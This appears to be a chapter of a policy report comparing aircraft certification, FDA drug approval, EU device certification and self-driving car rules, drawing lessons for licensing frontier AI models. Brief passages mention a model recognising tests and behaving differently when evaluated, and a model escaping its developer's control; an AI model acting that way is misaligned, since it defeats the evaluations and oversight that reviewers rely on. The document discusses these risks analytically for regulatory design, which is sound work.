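Delegation also has a long safety record. When the technical review came out, airliners worldwide had averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, and US airlines had had one passenger death in more than ten years. This is good evidence that certification as a whole can work with delegation. It doesn't show that delegation caused the low accident rate, because pilots, airlines, maintenance and air traffic control also contributed. The record also includes many older designs whose faults engineers had already found in service.

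The review team did not object to delegation in principle, but argued that the FAA needs enough experienced engineers to judge which decisions to keep. The FAA had two technical staff for each Boeing programme and may have delegated some decisions because it had nobody available to make them, which is harder to defend than delegating routine checks.

### The 2020 reform

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The law kept delegation but changed its terms:

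- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can move an aircraft's controls without a pilot's command.
- The FAA must check assumptions about pilots' behaviour before it delegates findings on critical design features.
- The FAA approves each authorised representative and assigns advisers to them.
- Representatives may speak directly to the FAA, and managers who interfere with their work face penalties.

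The law addresses much of what went wrong with MCAS, but the representatives who review Boeing's aircraft on the FAA's behalf are still Boeing employees. An expert panel set up under the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of their unit had reduced, but not removed, the opportunities to retaliate against them.

### Fines, prosecution and production limits

Before the crashes, the FAA mostly dealt with Boeing's violations through settlements. These are the main financial penalties and settlements from 2015 to 2025:

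| Date | Authority and subject | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | FAA, 13 investigations into production and compliance failures | $12 million, with up to $24 million more if Boeing broke the agreement |
| January 2021 | Justice Department, conspiracy to defraud the FAA over MCAS | $2.5 billion, including a $243.6 million criminal fine |
| February 2021 | FAA, failure to keep the 2015 agreement and two other cases | $6.6 million |
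| May 2021 | FAA, unapproved sensors and other production faults | At least $17 million |
| September 2022 | Securities and Exchange Commission, misleading investors about the MAX | $200 million |
| May 2025 | Justice Department, agreement to end the criminal case | $1.1 billion, including another $243.6 million fine |
| September 2025 | FAA, production faults and pressure on a representative | $3.1 million proposed |

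Boeing's gross profit in 2018 was almost $20 billion, which means it made the $12 million it agreed to pay in the 2015 settlement about every five hours. The 2021 criminal settlement was much larger, but $1.77 billion of it was compensation for airlines and $500 million was for the victims' families.

Under that settlement, prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing improved its compliance. In May 2024 they said it had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal in December. The Justice Department then negotiated the 2025 agreement, which did not require a guilty plea. The judge criticised its terms but dismissed the case that November. Lawyers for the families said they would appeal. The only person prosecuted over MCAS, the former chief technical pilot Mark Forkner, was acquitted in 2022.

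On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Nobody died. Boeing workers had removed the panel during production and left out four bolts when they put it back. The FAA grounded similar aircraft for inspection and capped MAX production at 38 a month, which it raised to 42 in October 2025. A binding cap can hurt a manufacturer far more than the FAA's fines. As a hypothetical example, a cap that delayed ten aircraft a month, each worth $50 million, would hold back $500 million in monthly revenue.

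The accident also shows that a regulator can take work back from a company and still miss a defect. The FAA had itself issued the airworthiness certificate for every new MAX since 2019, but this final check did not reveal the missing bolts. In September 2025, it let Boeing issue certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft again, with Boeing and the FAA alternating weeks. Earlier that month, it had proposed the $3.1 million fine, partly because a Boeing employee had allegedly pressed an authorised representative to approve a MAX that the representative thought did not meet the standards.

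### When an AI model changes after review

An AI developer could create the same problem by altering a model after a reviewer has accepted its safety case. Suppose that model M passes review as a chatbot, and its developer then connects it to automated laboratory equipment. The developer has not trained M any further, so it is still within the 10% extra training that its safety case allows. But M can now do things that the reviewer never considered. A few new values in a table likewise made MCAS much more dangerous, so the amount of new code or training is a poor measure of whether a change needs review.

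Small changes can also add up. If a developer must return to the reviewer only when an update raises M's score on a dangerous task by more than 5%, ten updates of 4% each would raise it by 48% without another review. The reviewer should compare each new version with the last one it approved, rather than with the one just before it.

AI developers can rerun automated tests on every version and withdraw a bad update quickly, which makes their task easier in one respect. But they find it harder to tell which parts of the safety case an update affects. An aircraft engineer can trace which systems use a sensor, whereas further training can change a model's behaviour in areas the developer was not trying to alter.

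An approval should therefore apply to a specific version with specified tools, users and safeguards. The reviewer should set in advance which changes require a new decision. Boeing's engineers themselves decided that the low-speed version of MCAS did not need a new safety assessment. An AI developer under pressure to release an update would have a similar incentive to decide that its old safety case still applied.

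## Drug approval and medical device certification

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) itself decides whether a company may test a new drug on people and, later, whether it may sell it. In Europe, private firms called notified bodies certify the riskier medical devices, and each manufacturer chooses and pays its own. Supporters of AI licensing usually have the FDA in mind. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called for an FDA-style system in October 2026 (Shibu, 2026, *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*). But the FDA relies on broad agreement about what to measure and how to run a trial, which AI safety lacks.

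### The two gates

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine that its laboratory had tested for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity. The medicine contained an antifreeze ingredient and killed more than 100 people. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a drug, but *Certified Safe* recounts that the FDA had only 60 days to object. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, later refused to approve thalidomide, which caused birth defects, mostly abroad. In 1962, after these birth defects, Congress extended the FDA's deadline to 180 days and required proof that drugs work.

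A new drug now goes through roughly these steps:

1. The company tests it in the laboratory and on animals.
2. It sends the FDA the results, details of how it makes the drug, and a plan for the first human trial.
3. The FDA has 30 days to review the plan. If it sees an unreasonable risk, or too little information to judge the risk, it imposes a clinical hold, and the trial can't start until the company has fixed the problem.
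4. The company runs trials in stages, usually from a few dozen people to several thousand. The FDA can impose a hold at any point.
5. The company applies to sell the drug, and the FDA approves it or sends a "complete response letter", which amounts to a rejection.

A clinical trial of a new drug can begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency objects, but the drug cannot be sold until the agency approves it.

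The two gates also have different standards. At the first, the FDA asks whether the experiment is reasonable, given how little anyone knows about the drug's effects on people. At the second, the drug's benefits must outweigh its risks, and the company needs "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from "adequate and well-controlled" studies. For a long time that evidence usually meant two successful trials, but since 1997 the law has allowed the FDA to accept one trial with other confirming evidence.

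The second trial is valuable because of how rarely luck strikes twice. Under the usual statistical test, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of looking effective in one trial. The chance that it looks effective in two independent trials is

0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625,

or one in 1,600.

### Training and release as separate decisions

An AI regulator could likewise decide on training and release separately. Before training, it would judge only whether the run was a reasonable experiment. It could still refuse to allow the model's release, as a drug regulator can refuse to approve a drug after allowing its trials. This separation would be useful because a developer that has spent heavily on a model will press hard to sell it.

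The comparison is weaker when it comes to who bears the risk. People in a drug trial agree to take part and bear most of the risk themselves, whereas Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests. An AI regulator therefore has less reason to let a developer pass the first stage of review just because the regulator hasn't objected.

Internal deployment also has no close parallel in medicine. A drug company gains little by giving an unapproved drug to its own staff, but an AI developer can use an unreleased model to write code and build the next model. If developers needed approval only before training and before release, they could profit from a model internally for months without seeking approval to release it. To prevent this, regulators would need to require separate approval for internal use.

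### How often the FDA refuses

Of 302 new drugs that companies first submitted between 2000 and 2012, the FDA approved half at the first attempt and almost three-quarters eventually. Its first-round refusal rate is far higher than the rate of about 18% at Australia's offshore regulator, even though it excludes the many drugs that companies abandon after disappointing trials.

*D3 Receptor-Targeted Cariprazine*, a review article about a psychiatric drug, lists some reasons for failed first applications. The right dose was uncertain in 15.9% of them, and in 13.2% the trial's endpoint (the outcome it measured) did not adequately reflect a benefit that patients would notice. Even in medicine, then, companies choose bad endpoints fairly often, despite having strong reasons to get them right.

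The FDA also has to reverse some of its approvals, but a withdrawal doesn't prove that the reviewers made a mistake. *When Public Health Goes Wrong* describes an argument by Daniel Carpenter and Michael Ting that there may be no error if nobody could have detected the harm beforehand and the agency watched for it properly afterwards. If a fatal side effect strikes one patient in 3,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has a 37% chance of producing no cases. If two million people then take the drug, about 670 will die from the side effect.

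The median review time fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, according to figures *Certified Safe* cites from Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers (2024), *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*. Over half of the products in that analysis used at least one special designation or faster route. Some faster routes let companies supply less evidence before approval and more afterwards. *Analysis of Supportive Evidence for US Food and Drug Administration Approvals* warns that the later evidence has not consistently arrived soon enough to guide doctors. An AI regulator that approved a model on condition of further tests would need a way to suspend the approval if the developer did not finish them.

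### Fees and deadlines

Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA substantial fees, and the agency has promised quick decisions in return. In 2008, the target was to decide 90% of new drug applications within ten months, and fees covered about half of the $680 million the agency spent reviewing new drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. By the early 2020s, fees paid for about two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs.

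Like Britain's nuclear regulator, the FDA can't lose a company's fee to a rival regulator when the company dislikes a decision. But the FDA negotiates its targets with the industry every five years, when Congress has to renew the fees. The pressure therefore comes from the industry as a whole, and is mainly to work quickly.

Carpenter, a Harvard professor, and his colleagues looked for signs that this affected safety. In a study published in March 2008, they compared drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They checked which ones later needed a severe "black box" warning or left the market for safety reasons.

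The FDA found mistakes in their data. Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five black box warnings, but said that the agency's own records had missed many too. These are the figures before and after the corrections:

| Version | Safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline | Safety problems among other drugs |
|---|---|---|
| March 2008 | 14% | 3% |
| July 2008 | 15% of 88 | 5% of 226 |

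The corrected percentages amount to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. If deadlines made no difference and the drugs were otherwise alike, a gap that large would appear by chance less than one time in 100.

The comparison's weak point is that the drugs may have differed in other ways. Reviewers may spend the most time on drugs that already worry them, and those drugs would have more problems later even without a deadline. Janet Woodcock, then the FDA's drug chief, gave another answer, telling CTV News that the agency "won't approve a drug if we are not ready" and could always refuse. Carpenter saw the deadlines as a proxy for pressure to approve drugs.

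Carpenter published a follow-up study with other colleagues in 2012, and it was disputed too. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli found errors in its data and said it had ignored obvious differences between the drugs. After correcting for both, they found no robust or statistically significant link between deadlines and safety problems. Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had also defended the agency in 2008, so neither side was neutral. The evidence justifies some suspicion of deadlines, but it doesn't establish that they cause unsafe approvals. An AI regulator could reduce the risk simply by making refusal the default when time runs out.

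### The approval of aducanumab

In March 2019, Biogen stopped two large trials of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, because an independent committee thought they were unlikely to show a benefit. The FDA approved the drug in June 2021. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a staff report for the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees, describes what happened in between.

In May 2019, a senior FDA official and Biogen's head of research discussed the abandoned trials at a conference. The FDA and Biogen then set up a working group to go through the data. They had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between July 2019 and July 2020. Nobody knows the full number because the FDA did not keep a clear record of informal contacts.

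The FDA and Biogen also wrote a joint briefing document for the FDA's outside advisers. The agency had previously done this only for cancer drugs on which there was broad agreement. On 9 October 2020, FDA staff asked Biogen to take a paragraph the agency had drafted and put it in the company's section. The document did not adequately describe FDA statisticians' doubts about the evidence.

None of the FDA's advisers voted to recommend approval of aducanumab, and an internal FDA council also viewed it unfavourably in April 2021. The agency considered the drug under the normal standard for nine months, then switched to its accelerated route and approved it after about three weeks of review. This route let the FDA rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that should predict a benefit but isn't one itself. The drug reduced plaque in the brain, and the FDA accepted this in place of proof that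 it slowed patients' decline.

One of the trials had eventually looked favourable at the high dose, while the other had not. A useless drug has about a 5% chance of succeeding in at least one of two trials (1 − 0.975²) and a one in 1,600 chance of succeeding in both. Biogen could give reasons why the trials differed, but it had looked for them after seeing the results.

The FDA then approved the drug for "people with Alzheimer's disease", although the trials had included only people in the early stages. Biogen expected revenue of up to $18 billion a year and initially charged $56,000 per patient.

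The FDA's own review called the collaboration atypical but concluded that the agency's contacts with Biogen before the advisory meeting were appropriate. When the congressional report came out, the agency again said its officials had acted appropriately and that it was already carrying out the recommendations, according to Roll Call's *House report questions FDA's approval of Alzheimer's drug* (2022). There was also a real case for approval, since patients had few other options. A later drug that removes the same plaque modestly slowed patients' decline in a large trial, which makes plaque removal look like a more reasonable surrogate in hindsight but doesn't establish that aducanumab worked.

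Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, in effect made its own decision about the evidence, separately from the regulator. It largely limited payment to patients in clinical trials, and Biogen gave up the drug in 2024. No buyer of AI systems has comparable influence.

The FDA was legally separate from Biogen and had all the data it wanted, but it lost some of its independence by helping the company build the argument for aducanumab that it then had to judge. Close contact can uncover facts, as METR's questions to Anthropic did, so an AI regulator shouldn't avoid it. But the people who work with a developer on its safety case should not also decide whether to accept it, and anyone advising the regulator should see the regulator's internal disagreements. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* finds that when the FDA departs from its advisers,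 it is usually more cautious than they are, so its approval of aducanumab against their advice was not typical.

### Notified bodies and the PIP implants

A European manufacturer of high-risk medical devices has them certified by a firm called a notified body rather than by a public agency. National authorities decide which firms qualify, and the manufacturer can hire any suitable one in the European Union.

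The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland to certify its breast implants. TÜV examined the design documents and audited the quality system, the procedures a factory follows to make every implant to the approved design. It made eight announced visits between 1998 and 2008. During those years it did not test the implants or inspect PIP's business records.

PIP was filling many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone. By the time French officials discovered this in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women had PIP implants. The company became insolvent, and a French court later sent its founder to prison for fraud.

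The number of visits made little difference because PIP could prepare for each one. Suppose an unannounced visit has a 30% chance of exposing a fraud like this. Eight such visits would have a 94% chance of exposing it. If the company can hide everything before each announced visit, eight of them would have no chance. AI evaluators have a similar problem when a developer chooses which version of a model they test, or when the model can recognise a test.

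The US FDA inspected PIP's factory in 2000 and sent the company a warning letter about its manufacturing. The inspection concerned saline implants, so the FDA did not discover the silicone fraud. Still, one visit by a public agency led to a formal warning, while TÜV continued to certify the company.

### What the courts decided

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed, sued TÜV for €40,000. According to Brick Court Chambers, she argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that it was not using the approved silicone. TÜV had already had a "nightmare time" in national courts over the scandal, according to *European Court Weighs In On TÜV Rheinland PIP Case* (Informa Pharma Intelligence, 2017).

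In February 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the law did not generally require a notified body to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check business records. A notified body did have to act if it had evidence that a device might not comply, but a reviewer that never checks business records is unlikely to find such evidence.

The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left national courts to decide whether patients could sue them, as Palmer and Campbell (2017), in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, explain. Those courts reached different results:

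- Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017.
- The same court held in another PIP case in 2020 that a notified body can in principle be liable to patients.
- A Paris appeal court held in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent.

Liability can offset some of the pressure to please a client. In a hypothetical case, a reviewer earns €50,000 a year from a manufacturer but faces a 1% yearly chance of paying €20 million for careless work. The expected loss is €200,000 a year, four times the fee. This incentive weakens if courts take a decade to decide, or if the damages would exceed everything the reviewer owns, as they easily could after an AI catastrophe.

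### The reform and its queue

Europe replaced the old rules with a stricter regulation, which has applied since May 2021. Notified bodies had to requalify under tougher criteria, and they must now audit each manufacturer without warning at least once every five years and test samples of its products. These changes address the worst failures in the PIP case, but manufacturers still choose and pay their reviewers. Europe has not tried the random assignment that worked in Gujarat.

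An inspector who visits once every five years and has a 30% chance of exposing a fraud on each visit has only a 51% chance of exposing it within ten years. The new rules therefore rely heavily on product tests as well as visits.

The reform also created a backlog, because the EU raised the standard before it had enough reviewers to apply it, as England did with tall buildings. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications under the new rules and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. Thousands of older certificates were due to expire in May 2024, and hospitals feared that they would lose devices they needed. In 2023 the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the type of device, for manufacturers that met certain conditions. Patients therefore went on using devices approved under the discredited rules.

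*Certified Safe* doubts that adding private reviewers, a natural answer for medical devices, would work for frontier AI. There are too few models each year to support a competitive market for reviews, and private reviewers would have little reason to share what they learned with each other.

### What Carpenter and Ezell say about AI

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell consider whether FDA-style regulation would suit AI. One benefit they identify is that companies do more testing before they apply for approval, because the regulator demands more evidence than the companies would have wanted for their own decisions.

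The AI Now Institute (2024), which studies the social effects of AI, argues that the drug industry was largely opaque before the FDA existed, and that the public gradually learned how drugs work through the agency's demands.

Carpenter and Ezell nevertheless think that a simple copy of the FDA would fit frontier AI badly. The table applies their four main reasons to drugs and models:

| What makes approval easier | A new drug | A frontier model |
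|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | A fixed substance, dose and use | A system whose abilities change with new training, tools and instructions |
| Harms with measurable probabilities | Doctors count side effects in trial patients | Experts disagree about which harms are possible |
| Harm that stays with the user | The patient bears most of it | It can spread to people who never used the model |
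| One company in control | The applicant makes and labels the drug | One company may train the model, another modify it and a third put it to use |

Defining what is being approved is manageable if each approval covers only one version of a model, as the 737 MAX case suggests it should. A drug's uses aren't fixed at approval either, since American doctors may prescribe it for a use that the FDA never reviewed. The spread of harm makes approval harder but also more necessary, and it is a reason to begin the review before training. Divided control is a problem mainly when a developer publishes the weights, because the developer then can't stop others from modifying the model. A regulator could decide on publication separately and apply a higher standard.

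Uncertainty about the harms is the most serious of the four. *Certified Safe*, which favours approval, acknowledges that nobody yet has a complete list of requirements for safe deployment, or reliable experiments for testing each one. It recommends that governments and companies improve the tests first. Carpenter and Ezell similarly suggest that regulators could learn from other kinds of AI regulation before trying full approval.

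Other critics object to the delay. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* points out that models often last only 10 to 15 months and have many harmless uses, so delay could do more harm than it does in medicine. A review that took the FDA's median of 11 months could outlast the model. But much of drug development is slow because patients take months or years to respond, and developers can run most tests on a model far more quickly.

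The FDA is a better example for its procedures. The Cato Institute, which generally opposes regulation, credits the agency with making technical decisions about specific risks and contrasts this with the White House's improvised controls on AI in June.

### What an AI trial would measure

Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, contrasts AI companies, which largely test their own products, with drug companies, which must run trials within the FDA's framework. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, an article for emergency physicians, explains that the FDA reviews reports of studies and doesn't test drugs itself, which makes the difference narrower. The drug company's tests are credible largely because the company and the FDA can agree on the endpoint, the control group and the analysis before anyone knows the result.

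A regulator could require a randomised trial to test part of an AI safety case. In the case for the hypothetical model M, for example, claim 1.2 is that novices who use a model that fails the five biological tasks get no further than novices with a search engine. The trial could test this claim on a harmless substitute task. If 2% of the search-engine group would succeed, the developer would need roughly 370 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 6% in the group using the model. A frontier developer could easily afford a trial of that size.

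Success on a harmless task is a surrogate endpoint, like plaque in the brain. In medicine, researchers can check a surrogate later by counting patients who die or decline. Nobody can run the corresponding trial for a biological attack, so the data could come only from a real attack, which regulators want to prevent.

A model being tested for misaligned behaviour may recognise the test and behave differently, whereas a drug acts the same way whether or not the patient is in a trial. Random assignment doesn't correct for this, because every run in a trial of the model is a test.

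The number of independent observations also differs. A drug trial with 3,000 patients gives reviewers 3,000 chances to see a side effect, and one patient's bad reaction does not harm the others. A million conversations with M give its developer plenty of evidence about rude or inaccurate answers. They give much less evidence about whether M would help one capable attacker or escape its developer's control, because all of them might lack the conditions under which it would do either.

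An AI regulator could still require developers, as in a drug trial, to register their tests and pass marks in advance, report every result and give reviewers the raw data. This would prevent developers from choosing favourable analyses, which is Leveson's worry. There would still be no agreed endpoint for catastrophe, so reviewers would have to judge the argument that connects the tests to the risk.

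## Self-driving vehicles

Public authorities already judge safety arguments for one kind of machine-learning system, the self-driving car. They have an advantage over reviewers of frontier models, because everyone agrees that crashes, injuries and deaths are the harms to count. But deaths are so rare per mile that a company can't drive far enough before launch to show that its cars cause fewer than human drivers do. New United Nations rules therefore require a safety case, and California adopted a similar requirement in April 2026. California had earlier suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a General Motors (GM) subsidiary, partly because it thought Cruise had misrepresented a crash. GM left the robotaxi business a little over a year later.

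### The United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026, governments at the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles, using the same rules under two treaties. Under the 1958 treaty, a manufacturer that gets approval in one country can sell the vehicle in the treaty's other member countries without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 treaty, which has no mutual recognition. Officials expect the rules to take effect in January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

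The law firm Sidley summarised the draft in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A manufacturer must have:

- a safety case arguing that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk in the conditions it is designed for, such as certain roads, speeds and weather;
- a safety management system that covers the vehicle's whole life, with periodic internal and external audits;
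- results from simulations, test tracks and real roads, with evidence that the simulations are credible;
- a process for monitoring vehicles in service and reporting safety problems to the authorities;
- a data recorder in each vehicle.

The authorities can ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests, but they have no numerical limit to apply. The general standard requires the system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and draft guidance lets each manufacturer explain how it interprets this. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* states that no single approach is presumed better. Developers have similar freedom under the EU's rules for general-purpose AI.

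The World Forum may not adopt the guidance until March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026), so authorities could receive the first safety cases before agreeing on how to interpret them.

Mutual recognition also makes the weakest authority matter to every country that accepts its approvals. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether authorities that accept another country's approval needed the required competencies. Britain's representative answered that only the authority granting the approval needed them, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A manufacturer can choose where to apply, so it might look for a lenient authority, as a European device maker could look for a lenient notified body. A public authority needs the business less than a notified body does, but it may want to attract a carmaker.

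Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own regulations. China has been preparing national rules that follow the draft but add more detail.

### European and British approval

The EU adopted rules for fully automated vehicles in 2022. A national authority grants type approval, which covers a vehicle design rather than each car. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the manufacturer has to document that the driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks in the relevant scenarios and throughout its life. This documentation serves much the same purpose as a safety case. The manufacturer also needs a safety management system.

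In Britain, a self-driving vehicle first needs type approval, in which officials will apply the UN requirements, including the safety case. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary then decides whether it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. Once the vehicle is on the road, a regulator can demand data and impose sanctions, independent investigators can examine incidents, and the transport secretary must report on the fleet every year.

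Most of this system is not yet running. The government consulted on ten draft safety principles until 9 September 2026 and plans to put the final version before Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), an association of insurance brokers. The government expects to have the full framework in place by late 2027.

The government proposes to require self-driving vehicles to be as safe as a "careful and competent" human driver. In *Automated vehicles* (2026), the Department for Transport explains that this standard is higher than the average driver's, because the average includes drivers who are drunk, distracted or careless. Some respondents wanted a higher standard still, since a machine doesn't get tired. The department replied that nobody had defined one, and that a stricter test would delay cars that could save lives.

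It also rejected a numerical target. Small trials would not produce enough data for a statistically significant result, and nobody would know the number of deaths and injuries until after the transport secretary had authorised the vehicle. Officials will assess the vehicle's behaviour instead, such as whether it anticipates hazards, obeys traffic law and adapts to the weather. The Dutch authority is considering a similar approach for a lane-keeping system, which would be compared with a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

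A regulator can test such behaviour before launch, which is a large practical advantage. But a car could pass every test and still fail in a situation the examiners had not thought of.

### California's permits

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, which do not explicitly address driverless systems. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) explains that states decide who may test and deploy driverless vehicles. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles issues the permits, and the Public Utilities Commission separately regulates companies that run driverless taxis.

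The California DMV's rules of 28 April 2026 create hold points by requiring a company to test with a safety driver, then without one, before it applies to deploy commercially. The company must drive 50,000 test miles in each phase, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles, and prepare a safety case for its hardware, software and operations. It must also report system failures, hard braking and vehicles that get stuck, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

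The DMV can now limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed or operation in bad weather, so it no longer has to choose between suspending the whole service and waiting when a problem is moderate. In September 2025, police in San Bruno saw a driverless car make an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because there was no driver (ABC7 News, *Driverless cars can now get citations*). Police will be able to send the manufacturer a notice in such cases.

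| Rules | Safety case | Who assesses it | Standard | After approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN, 1958 treaty | Required | The national authority that grants approval | No unreasonable risk; at least as safe as a competent and careful driver | Audits, monitoring and incident reports |
| EU | Equivalent documentation required | A national type-approval authority | No unreasonable risk | Safety management and reports from service |
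| Britain | Required through type approval | The type-approval authority; the transport secretary then authorises the vehicle | At least as safe as a careful and competent driver | Regulator, investigators and an annual fleet report |
| California | Required | The DMV | Safe hardware, software and operations, with no numerical limit | Regular data reports; the DMV can restrict or suspend |

### Why 300 million miles are not enough

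Suppose a reviewer wants 95% confidence that a self-driving system causes deaths no more often than human drivers, who in the United States have roughly one per 100 million miles. If the system's true rate were exactly the same, the chance of driving n miles without a death would be e^(−n/100 million). The company has to drive until that chance falls to 5%:

n = 100 million × ln 20 ≈ 300 million miles.

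By the statistical rule of three, after n miles without a failure, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n per mile. Showing that self-driving cars fail no more than once per 100 million miles would therefore take about 300 million miles without a failure. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need almost 14 years to cover that distance.

Even a system twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail this test, because it would have a 78% chance of at least one death in 300 million miles. After one death, the company would need about 474 million miles in total to reach the same confidence. The company would also update its software many times during testing, and evidence about an earlier version may not apply to the current one, as the Boeing 737 MAX showed.

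California's 50,000-mile requirement can't reveal much about deaths, because a system 100 times as deadly as a human driver would have a 95% chance of completing a phase without killing anyone. The requirement is useful for finding faults that occur more than about once every 17,000 miles.

Injuries are more frequent than deaths, so companies can learn about them sooner. *Automated vehicles* cites research by Waymo, Google's sister company, that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury. This is good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average drivers do. But Waymo supplied the data on its own cars for both studies, and neither result directly shows that the cars match a careful and competent driver. Even a system as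 deadly as a human driver would have a 57% chance of causing no deaths over 56.7 million miles.

Reviewers therefore need simulation, in which a company can repeat a rare event thousands of times. Suppose a pedestrian falls in front of a car once every 10 million miles, and the simulated car kills the pedestrian one time in 100, which adds one death per billion miles. If the simulation is too easy and the real car kills the pedestrian one time in ten, this scenario alone would cause as many deaths per mile as human drivers cause in total. These figures are invented, but they show why the UN rules require evidence that simulations are credible. Simulation also can't reveal a danger that nobody thought to include.

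Auditors can check whether a self-driving company's engineers investigate near misses, update their list of hazards and have the authority to stop a launch. These checks help a reviewer judge whether the company would notice that its estimate was wrong, though they don't yield a death rate.

Staged release limits the damage an unsafe system can do while evidence about its safety accumulates. If each car drives 50,000 miles a year, a fleet of 100 cars that are ten times as deadly as human drivers would cause one death every two years on average. A fleet of 8,000, about the number of private robotaxis in China and the United States in 2025, would cause 40 deaths a year. AI developers can also limit early access, but this protects the public less if a single failure could be catastrophic.

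A lower death rate wouldn't be enough to make self-driving cars acceptable. Koopman and Widen argue that companies must also avoid negligent driving and not shift risk onto vulnerable people. If robotaxis cut total traffic deaths in a city from 100 to 60 but raised pedestrian deaths from 20 to 30, people who never chose to ride in one would be less safe. One of Britain's draft principles is that companies should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group.

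### The crash in San Francisco

In August 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet while the agency investigated, and Cruise agreed.

On the night of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The human driver fled. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

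The first impact would have been hard for any driver to avoid, but the second movement was a failure of the system. A regulator needed to know about that movement to decide whether the rest of the fleet could fail in the same way.

Cruise met DMV officials the next day. The DMV says the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. It learned about the dragging from another agency and received the full video ten days after the meeting. Cruise said it had shown the full video at the meeting.

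The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, gave a third account in January 2024. It found that Cruise staff had intended to inform regulators by playing the full video, but that internet problems probably kept some officials from seeing all of it clearly. The staff did not describe the dragging aloud, although more than 100 Cruise employees knew about it by then. The firm criticised Cruise's leadership and its "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that executives had set out to deceive regulators. That conclusion deserves some caution because Cruise paid for the investigation. The account is still damaging to Cruise, because an open company would have begun by telling regulators about the dragging.

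### The suspension and the penalties

On 24 October 2023, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment with immediate effect. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a safety driver. Two days later, it stopped operating its driverless cars nationwide. In November, it recalled the software in 950 cars, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned. In December, it cut about a quarter of its staff.

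The financial penalties came later:

- In June 2024, the Public Utilities Commission approved a $112,500 settlement over the information Cruise had withheld.
- In September 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, imposed a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports.
- In November 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. Prosecutors deferred the case for three years.

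These add up to about $2.1 million, or 0.02% of the more than $10 billion that GM had spent on Cruise. In December 2024, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The suspension probably contributed, because Cruise lost a year and much public trust, but GM might have reached the same decision without it.

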